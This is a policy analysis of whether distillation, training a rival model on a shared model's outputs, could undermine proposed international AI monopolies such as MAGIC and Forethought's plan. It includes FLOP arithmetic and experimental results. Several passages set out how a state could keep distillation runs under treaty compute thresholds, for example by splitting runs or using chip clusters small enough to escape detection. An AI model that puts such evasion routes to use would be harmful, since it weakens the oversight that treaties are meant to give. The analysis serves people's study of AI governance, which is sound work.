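# Distillation from shared model outputs as a threat to an international AI monopoly

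## What an international AI monopoly would share, and what distillation is

An international AI monopoly is a proposed arrangement in which governments agree that only one jointly run body may develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Countries outside the body would give up building such systems in return for part of what it produces, which could be scientific findings, a share of its profits or paid use of its models. No such body exists, and in 2026 the most capable models come from several competing companies, mainly in the United States and China.

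Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It matters to the proposal because customers who use a model receive its outputs and can keep them. If a country used those outputs to train a model of nearly the same ability, it would end the monopoly without breaking into anyone's computers.

### Reasons for a single developer

The case for an international AI monopoly begins with the rivalry between the companies building advanced AI, which causes some of the danger, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A unified project could choose its own balance between making models stronger and making them safe, and the governments behind it could continue to restrict it as they saw fit.

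Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, also argue that a model's abilities can grow quickly during training, so inspecting the finished model may be too late. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of work.) They conclude that overseers must be able to abort a training run partway, and that this requires one closely supervised facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else. They also expect cautious developers to lose out in an open market, because connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it both more capable and easier to sell.

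*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly concerned with time. In an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems speed up AI research itself, a developer with no close rival would be free to slow down, and the author thinks even a pause of a few months could be "hugely valuable". Such a developer could also ban especially dangerous uses and more easily protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever holds them run and alter it. The author asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", so a copy that took outsiders two years to make would do much less damage to this plan than one that took two months.

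One developer would also hold a great deal of power. Compared with regulated private companies, it would create a risk that someone abuses that power and would probably innovate less, according to Forethought. A single signatory state might also look weak beside a successful global project, and the project would need cooperation between states on a perhaps unprecedented scale.

Many people who worry about the same dangers want something other than an international monopoly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous progress while keeping today's safe applications available. A jointly monitored project is one of the proposal's conditions for ending the halt. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, now wants governments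 to prohibit superintelligence worldwide (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, September 2026). *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, but publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, also prefers many successful competitors under shared safety standards to a single winner.

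Distillation is most damaging to plans that depend on exclusivity, meaning that only the international body has models above an agreed level of capability. If all research is public, there is no secret lead to copy. Some plans that are not global also depend on exclusivity. The US-led partnership of allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would cut the number of efforts at the frontier "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and it would have the same lead to protect.

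### Why outsiders would receive anything

States that gain nothing from a monopoly have little reason to respect it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe this as a collective action problem. All states may be better off with common limits, yet each has an incentive to ignore them, and a country with a weak AI industry may fear that joining would stop it from ever having a strong one. Benefits that depend on compliance give states a reason to comply. They also make losing a race less harmful, so a lagging state that is credibly promised money and technology may do better by cutting its own investment than by gambling on catching up.

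Forethought has a narrower group in mind, namely countries that could steal weights or cut corners on safety to compete. It wants these countries to benefit actively from the arrangement so that they have less reason for theft, espionage or brinkmanship. A country that breaks the rules would lose all trade in AI-related goods.

However, Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing a technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, tempting the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Distillation is one way the gap could narrow. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn that a state which imports closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps, depends on a supplier that can degrade the service, withhold the best capabilities or cut it off. They propose that middle-sized powers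 pool their chips, researchers and data to build their own frontier models, without giving anyone a monopoly. A country that paid for access to a monopoly's models would still have this dependency, and so a reason to want its own model, which may give it a motive for distillation.

### MAGIC: results first, models later

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed its treaty would order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI companies work with, to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), which they thought appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. They also sketch a version with two thresholds, in which runs above the lower one would face audits and reporting duties and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. States that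 stayed out, or signed and then cheated, would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.

They chose computing power because chips are physical and easy to detect, and because cloud companies already track how much their customers use. They concede that the measure may fail as advanced models become smaller and cheaper to build, and they propose lowering the threshold over time.

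The signatories would receive the benefits. In the proposal, these would first be scientific breakthroughs, such as a cure for cancer, from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The facility would release a result only after checking that it posed no safety risk. Sharing this knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing, so all members could have it. If its systems proved safe enough, MAGIC would then move on to general-purpose AI, and members would share the economic gains from deploying it.

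The proposal leaves open how a member would deploy such a system. The member might hold a copy or send requests to a machine elsewhere, and the difference matters a lot for the risk of imitation. The facility would keep its specialised hardware isolated from the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate compartments. In one variant, outsiders could remotely use a "compute bank", a pool of computing power, but this would not give them access to MAGIC's models.

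The paper never mentions distillation or API access (sending requests to a model over a network and receiving its outputs, without holding its weights). The closest it comes is a warning about MAGIC's own research. If the facility found ways to reach the same ability with smaller systems, outsiders could use those methods to make the largest existing models far stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want research vetted before it reaches other scientists, including those from signatory countries. This vetting covers published methods, but a rival can learn from a model's answers without any methods from the facility.

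### Intelsat for AGI: access for countries in good standing

Forethought's plan takes its name and much of its design from Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity. Votes would be allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52%.

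Members would agree to train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to verify that the model would not become able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. This threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's. The organisation could change it as algorithms improved.

A non-member would be in good standing, and so entitled to benefits, on two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. In return the draft treaty offers:

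- a fraction of the profits, through a reserve of 10% of the equity, half of it in equal parts per country and half by population
- the right to buy API access to models that the organisation has chosen to open up, and to trade for new products that AI has developed
- commitments not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on its soil
- a fair share of newly valuable resources.

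Elsewhere the author describes the access as "cheap" and "restricted" but does not spell out the restrictions. They might include refusing to answer questions about weapons or capping how much text a country may buy, and of these only the cap would do much to hinder bulk copying. Before selling access to a model, the organisation would also decide when to deploy it and when to release its weights. These are "major decisions" that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could not make them alone. The members could therefore keep their best model to themselves and sell access to a weaker one.

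The draft treaty contains no clause on distillation and gives members no explicit ground for punishing a country that does it. It defines a "secure" model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, and that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. Training a copy on purchased answers neither steals the model nor alters it. A country that bought access, trained its own model on the answers and stayed below 10^27 FLOP would meet both conditions of good standing, unless the members chose to count distillation as aggressive action. Members could still write a ban into the contract for access and vote on the country's standing.

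### Which benefits carry outputs

The benefits in these plans differ greatly in how much of a model's behaviour they expose. Dennis and colleagues sort possible benefits by where they arise: the resources for developing AI (chips, data, talent, training methods), access to finished systems, and money. For distillation, it is more useful to sort them by whether the recipient receives a large body of the model's own outputs.

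| Benefit | Example | Outputs in bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | MAGIC's medical findings | Seldom. A large file of predictions would be an exception, but it would cover one narrow task. |
| Products | Goods that AI has designed; applications that run on a model | None from a drug or a machine. Some from software that a model wrote, or from a chat application. |
| Revenue | Forethought's 10% equity reserve | None. |
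| API access | Forethought's paid access for countries in good standing | Yes, in reply to questions that the recipient chooses. |
| Weights | Release after a two-thirds vote | Yes, without limit, but the recipient already has the model and need not imitate it. |

Products vary the most in how much they reveal about the model behind them. A new medicine reveals almost nothing about the model that helped to find it, but a million lines of code written by the same model can all be used as training data. Even so, the recipient of code or a scientific finding gets only what the producer chose to make, whereas an API customer can aim its questions at the skills its own model lacks.

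Price would do little to limit distillation. Dennis and colleagues estimated that a month's moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cost about $18 at the beginning of 2025, for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent and a million received. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India. At the same rate, a billion tokens each way would cost about $18,000, a negligible sum for a government. Cheap access for poor countries, one of the main attractions of the bargain, would lower the cost further.

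Dennis and colleagues favour "structured access" for powerful systems, in which the provider keeps the weights, limits how far customers can modify the model's behaviour and enforces rules on use. These controls work against many kinds of misuse, but customers still receive the model's outputs. In discussing data as a resource for AI development, they note that producing large amounts of high-quality synthetic data, meaning machine-generated training material, requires access to a powerful AI system. An API provides that access, so selling it also gives customers one of the ingredients of a rival model.

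### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the usual purpose as giving the student much of the ability of a more powerful teacher without the computation needed to train from scratch. The student's developer usually starts from a base model, which has already been trained on a large body of text. The base model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

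Suppose a developer wants a student that is better at mathematics. It sends the teacher many thousands of problems, such as "A tank holds 240 litres, loses 8 litres a minute through a leak and gains 3 from a tap. When is it empty?" The teacher writes that the tank loses 5 litres a minute overall, and that 240 divided by 5 gives 48 minutes. These intermediate steps are the reasoning trace, and they give the student much more to learn from than the answer "48" alone. The developer stores each problem with its worked solution, discards the wrong solutions, and trains the base model on the rest. It then tests the student on problems from outside the collection to see whether it has only memorised the examples.

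Let x be a problem, y the teacher's written solution, and q(y | x) the probability that the student assigns to that solution. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the average of −log q(y | x) over the whole collection, which makes the student more likely to write the teacher's solutions. A fuller version trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, including those it did not choose, so each token carries more information. A laboratory has these probabilities for its own models, but a customer with API access usually receives only text.

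Most distillation is routine: a laboratory uses its own large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student, which it sells at a lower price. Unauthorised distillation uses the same technique on a teacher whose provider has forbidden it, and the spread of API access has made this much easier to attempt. Two quantities largely describe an outsider's resources: the query budget, or total number of requests it can make, and the data budget, or number of different questions it has available to ask. A state with good standing, public money and a national university system would have plenty of both.

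Someone who steals a model's weights must break into a computer or corrupt an insider, but gets a model that is ready to run. A distiller sends ordinary requests, perhaps as a paying customer, and uses the answers to train a different model. It must supply its own base model, chips and engineers, and the result may be worse than the teacher in ways that are hard to see at first. Forethought's defences against theft include encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that nobody can unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of those members. MAGIC's isolated hardware serves the same purpose. Neither measure prevents distillation from answers the organisation has already sold.

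Both plans also rely on compute thresholds as a defence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists knowledge distillation among the techniques that might let developers raise a model's capabilities while staying under such a limit. But a small training run threatens the monopoly only if it produces a near-equivalent model, one so close to the best model the monopoly shares that exclusivity is lost in practice. Can a country produce one with access to the API but not the weights?

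## Whether a compute limit would catch a distilled rival

A compute threshold counts arithmetic operations, so it stops a distilled model only if distillation takes a great many of them. The number required depends on what the student model learns from each answer.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard form of the method, based on the observation that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

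A model first produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens. Write v_i for the teacher's logit for token i, and z_i for the student's. The same formula turns both into probabilities:

p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i is the student's, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every possible token j. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T flattens the probabilities. Three tokens with logits 10, 5 and 0 get probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5. The ranking is unchanged, but the unlikely tokens now have enough weight to affect the student.

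Training then minimises a weighted average of two errors:

L = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + w × (−log q_c)

The first error is large when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. The second uses the student's probabilities at T = 1 and applies only when the developer knows the correct answer, c. The weight w sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with w well below one half. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which weaken the first error's effect on training by roughly that amount.

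"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, which closed 91% of the gap. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after the researchers adjusted one of its settings, using the test set to choose the size of the adjustment. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

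These were tiny networks by today's standards, and the students had the teacher's full probabilities. Still, a student does not have to be much smaller than its teacher. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student with the same capacity can match or outperform the teacher. This matters to a country that wants a near-equivalent model rather than a small one.

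### Learning from text alone

The gradient determines how far and in which direction each of the student's logits moves. When an API customer trains on the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the gradient for token i is q_i − p_i, where q_i is the student's probability and p_i is the teacher's. When the customer receives only text, the gradient is q_i − s_i, where s_i is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. If the teacher samples tokens from its own probabilities, s_i averages p_i over many samples, so text moves the student in the same direction on average, but with much more noise.

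Suppose the teacher is solving the leaking-tank problem and has written "so it empties after 240". For the next word, it might give "divided" a 70% chance, a division sign 29%, and "minus" 0.01%. A laboratory that owns the teacher gets all these numbers. A customer gets only the word "divided", and would have to sample the same sentence about ten thousand times to see "minus" once. In practice this isn't necessary, because the student also learns from thousands of similar sentences, but it needs more text to learn the same thing than it would with the probabilities. Hinton and colleagues note that a student trained on probabilities can often manage with much less data than the original model used.

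The customer also can't raise the temperature afterwards, since it never receives the logits. It learns mainly about the things it asks about. A digit-reading student given only labels would have learned nothing about 3s from pictures of other digits.

A state could make up for much of this by buying more answers and choosing its questions well. Hidden reasoning is harder to replace, because extra copies of a final answer do not contain the steps behind it.

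### What the answers save

Distillation saves the most compute in finding good answers. Developers improve a model's reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, while a teacher succeeds half the time. The base model must write about a hundred solutions to get a correct one, and the teacher about two. The harder the problem, the more compute using the teacher saves.

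Bought answers also replace some of the specialists who would otherwise write and check training examples. They could replace the early part of reinforcement learning too, since the student model would start at a higher skill level. It would probably still need some reinforcement learning of its own, especially on long tasks where its mistakes differ from the teacher's.

A country that distills a model from shared outputs must still supply the base model, chips and engineers itself. The student model can learn to solve differential equations from worked solutions only because its base model already learned the language, notation and basic mathematics from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The country needs chips both to train the student and to run it for a whole population, and its engineers must connect the model to search engines, files and other software and test the result.

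### The arithmetic of one run

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens operations. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, which in some designs are only part of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to compute the gradient takes about four more.

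Assume that a country collects 16 million exchanges with the shared model, a number taken from a real case of alleged distillation. Assume also that each exchange is 5,000 tokens long and that the student has 50 billion active parameters. The collection then holds 8 × 10^10 tokens, and one training pass over it costs

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about 40 times below the threshold of 10^24 FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC, and about 40,000 times below Forethought's 10^27. Training a new base model of the same size on 2 × 10^13 tokens, 250 times as much text, would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. All of these inputs are assumptions, so readers may want to try other values.

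| Run | Active parameters | Tokens processed | FLOP | Share of MAGIC's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 16 million exchanges | 50 billion | 8 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.4% |
| Smaller student | 10 billion | 8 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.5% |
| Exchanges four times as long | 50 billion | 3.2 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 10% |
| Ten passes | 50 billion | 8 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 24% |
| Student ten times as large | 500 billion | 8 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 24% |
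| All three increases together | 500 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 960% |
| New base model | 50 billion | 2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | 600% |

The distiller exceeds MAGIC's threshold only when several inputs rise at once. Even the most compute-intensive distillation in the table uses about one-hundredth of the compute allowed by Forethought's limit.

Counting only a single pass leaves out some of the compute developers use. They run many trials that fail, and they often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which may use more compute than the distillation did. If it used ten times as much, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still roughly a quarter of MAGIC's threshold. Failed trials matter less legally, because a per-run limit excludes them unless the treaty adds runs together.

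The sum also leaves out the computation that produced the answers, which runs on the international body's own machines and does not count toward a threshold on the customer's training runs. If the teacher had a trillion active parameters, it would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to read and write those 8 × 10^10 tokens, nearly seven times as much as the student's training pass.

Other proposals set the limit lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a comparison of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would be the only developer of models above 10^23 FLOP. Four training passes over the 16 million exchanges would stay just under that limit, and a fifth would exceed it. The review also describes a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that replaces the FLOP limit with a judgement about "tolerable" risk. Such a rule could cover a distilled model however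 little computation it took, but somebody would have to judge the risk before training.

### Base models that already exist

MAGIC's threshold would block the training of a new base model but permit the distillation. A country that wanted a near-equivalent model would therefore look for an existing base model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight, so anyone who has downloaded one has a base model that MAGIC's threshold would forbid them to train.

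A treaty cannot recall open-weight models that have already been released. Distillers can therefore start from the best one available when the treaty begins, and each stronger release before then leaves them less to learn from the monopoly's answers. In this respect, delaying the treaty helps future distillers. If a monopoly began soon and shared only modest models, open-weight models might already match what it was selling. If it moved far ahead before sharing anything, the old open-weight models might be too weak to learn everything they could from its answers, though the arithmetic cannot show how weak they would have to be.

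The new base model in the table, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is about 170 times below Forethought's threshold of 10^27. A country in good standing could lawfully train it and then distil the shared model into it, and the two runs together would use less than 1% of the limit. The threshold would still prevent outsiders from matching the very largest training runs through compute alone, which may be all it is meant to do.

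Better training methods also make any fixed limit less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a base model as good as the one in the table would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and about 7 × 10^23 after two, so it would fall below MAGIC's threshold in less than two years. This assumes that research outside the monopoly continues at its historical pace, which a strict treaty would be meant to prevent.

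Lowering the threshold over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would work reasonably well against new base models. But stopping the example distillation run would take an immediate 40-fold cut, which would also cover a lot of ordinary work on existing models. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) offers a middle course by making MAGIC's lower threshold stricter. Above this "danger threshold", developers would have to give regulators positive evidence that their model is safe. Miotti does not put a number on the threshold, but it would need to be around 10^22 to bring the example run under review.

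### The limits in the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement of November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft creates no monopoly, but it is the only one of these proposals with a separate limit for changing models that already exist. It sets three levels:

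- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training runs are illegal.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal. Post-training normally means further training after a model's first large run, but the draft also applies the word to any training of a model that predates the agreement.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a run needs advance approval and monitoring. Below that, developers need no permission.

The wide definition of post-training is meant to address open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think governments can stop large modifications to them. Distilling a monopoly's answers into an old open-weight model would count as post-training and be subject to the 10^23 limit.

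The single pass of 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP is about a quarter of that limit, so it would need approval but would not be automatically illegal. Ten passes would be illegal, as would a single pass for a student ten times as large. Splitting the work into several runs might get around the ban, because the draft limits each run and its definitions do not settle whether the compute of successive runs on one model is added together.

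Approval would be a serious obstacle. The developer would have to submit all its training code and give officials supervised access to its training data, so 16 million answers from the shared model would be hard to disguise. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data generation, so the list could exclude training on another model's answers. Another article restricts research into methods designed to evade the thresholds, but the draft would need to specify whether that covers distillation, which has been public for more than a decade.

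*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an alternative version with the same numerical limits, but it is weaker here because it treats 30 days without a reply as approval. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, so the rule matters mainly if the agency is short of staff or has hundreds of applications to read.

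A developer could also stay below 10^22 FLOP, where it would not need approval. That is enough compute to train a model with 50 billion active parameters for one pass over about 6.7 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each. A developer that bought 16 million answers could legally train such a model on the best 40%, or train a student with 10 billion active parameters on all of them. The training limits don't cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting.

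Breaking the rules in secret is easier for a distiller than for anyone training a base model. Under the draft, chips may stay outside monitored facilities as long as no cluster exceeds the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. The same chips could complete the example distillation run in about 18 days, if the model fit in their memory, and would reach the 10^23 limit in 73 days. Training the new base model on them would take 12 years. A thousand chips could train it in about ten weeks, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of that size might be detected, while those below a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find.

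Inspectors would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation its training used, but nobody can yet reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. Distillation is a partial exception, because the teacher model already exists and inspectors could test it. If a country applied to train a model on the answers of one that writes working cyberattacks, inspectors would have a fair idea of the abilities it wanted the new model to have, even if the training run was small.

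## Experiments on how much ability passes through outputs

Distillation fits under most of the proposed compute limits, so the threat it poses depends on how good the student becomes. Researchers test the student before and after training and compare both scores with the teacher's on the same test. The share of the gap closed is

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

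A student that rises from 20% to 50% when its teacher scores 80% has closed half the gap. The 91% for Hinton's digit-reading network comes from the same calculation, using errors instead of scores.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the student starts close to the teacher, because a tiny change in score is then a large part of the gap. A high ratio can also hide a big difference in reliability. If a student starts at zero and reaches 90% while its teacher scores 99%, it has closed 91% of the gap but still fails ten times as often. For a body that sells work nobody else can do, those failures may matter more than the average score.

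### Early imitators of ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups trained open models, including Vicuna, on answers from ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from one sharing site. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

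But on tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the students did no better than their own base models and sometimes did worse. In a narrower experiment, students trained only on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Base model | Training data | Score on Natural Questions | Share of the gap closed |
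|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 17 | |
| 7 billion parameters | General conversations | 10 | −50% |
| 7 billion parameters | 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 36% |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 20 | |
| 13 billion parameters | General conversations | 15 | −45% |
| 13 billion parameters | 6,000 targeted examples | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT (the teacher) | | 31 | |

A negative share means that training moved the student away from its teacher.

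The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student answered a question about a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* found a similar pattern in students with under a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. They closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

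Gudibande and colleagues think a model acquires most of its knowledge in its first large training run, and that later training mainly teaches it to bring out that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the data used in that run, too little to add much. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations to the imitation data.

This is fairly good news for a monopoly whose customers have weak base models. The targeted result is less reassuring, because a government could repeat the process for each skill it wanted. The experiment also used only simple methods of collecting answers and training on them, and the researchers said better methods might work.

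### Training on reasoning traces

The 2023 student models learned from ordinary conversations, which seldom include much of the reasoning behind an answer. *OpenThoughts* (2025) credits the change since then to models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which let users read long reasoning traces that developers could use to train students.

DeepSeek trained open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples written by its own model, R1. Of these samples, 600,000 contained reasoning, according to *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the distilled models beat the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that the distilled models did as well as or better than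 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of 2024, on several mathematics and coding tests.

Some developers needed much less data. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* describes s1.1-32B, a student that learned from only 1,000 R1 traces and matched OpenAI's o1-preview. A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics, so the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, probably knew it already, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the result agrees with the 2023 study's finding that training on outputs brings out ability the base model already has, and base models had much more ability by 2025.

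Even the largest of these runs used little compute. At 5,000 tokens per sample, training the 70-billion-parameter student on one pass through DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the level at which the MIRI draft first requires approval.

DeepSeek was the teacher's owner, so it could read everything R1 wrote. A country buying access from an international body might get much less.

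### What a paying customer could learn

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the customer's position in *The Distillation Game*. Most of the paper is about defences that alter the teacher's outputs, but they also trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on material from three undefended commercial models. They tested this student on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

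| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the traces raised GSM8K scores about 50 points more than training on the question-answer pairs did, and MATH scores between one and five points more. The best student closed at least 54% of the gap to the commercial teachers on GSM8K and at least 15% on MATH. These are minimums because they assume the teachers solved every problem. The shares can be calculated exactly for an open-weight teacher that the researchers also used, a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH. Its own student reached about 57% and 15%, which closed 65% of the gap on GSM8K and 23% on MATH.

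The results on the two tests probably differ because of what the student already knew. A typical GSM8K problem is to find how far Jack drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. This takes a few multiplications, which a small model can do once it has learned to write them down in order. A competition problem may require a theorem or trick that the student has never mastered, and 5,000 worked examples won't cover them all.

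Longer solutions also give the student more chances to make a mistake. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem 59% of the time, but a twenty-step problem only 12% of the time. For the open-weight teacher, the researchers also capped each solution at 1,024 tokens, which long MATH solutions are more likely to reach.

The 50-point gain on GSM8K, and so the share of the gap closed, may overstate how much mathematics the student learned. The untrained student scored below 1% on primary-school problems, which is surprisingly low for a model of this kind. It may have been failing to lay out its work or to give an answer that the grader recognised, and part of the gain would then come from learning to do these things.

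Many commercial providers hide the full reasoning trace and show customers a shorter summary. Allouah and colleagues found that summaries taught the student less than full traces but still gave it substantial ability, while answers alone were generally less useful. Summaries may reveal more in longer jobs, such as writing software or operating a computer, where the model shows many intermediate results. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a distiller could learn from these results as well.

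The student models also faced restrictions that a government would not. They trained only on what the teacher had already written for a fixed set of problems, and could not choose their questions, ask follow-ups or rewrite the answers. *The Distillation Game* therefore treats its figures as a lower bound on what a determined customer could extract.

### Stronger teachers and larger students

A monopoly's best model would be a much stronger teacher than any of these, and a state could afford a much larger student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examined an old worry that small students learn badly from very large teachers. When one teacher performed much better than another, the student gained more from the better one despite the larger difference in size. This held only for tasks on which distillation worked at all, and on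 some logic puzzles distillation helped little with either teacher.

*ActionOPD* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its students learned from the teacher's choice of actions, so student and teacher did not need to divide text into the same tokens. The students gained 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks kept out of training. The larger of two students ended up stronger, as did students of the stronger teacher.

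Larger students do not always gain more from distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that matching the teacher's probabilities raised the olympiad mathematics score of a student with 0.6 billion parameters by 4.3 points, did not change the score of one with 4 billion, and lowered the score of one with 8 billion by a point. The 4-billion student was solving only 48% of the problems, so it had plenty of room to improve. These results cover only one method, which relies on information that API customers seldom receive.

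The result closest to a full copy comes from a very narrow task. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five commercial models scored the sentences in 10,000 documents on whether they would hold readers' attention, and an open-weight student with 8 billion parameters learned from their combined scores. This student kept 90% of the five models' joint advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best single model. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63%.

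### Methods that leave the weights unchanged

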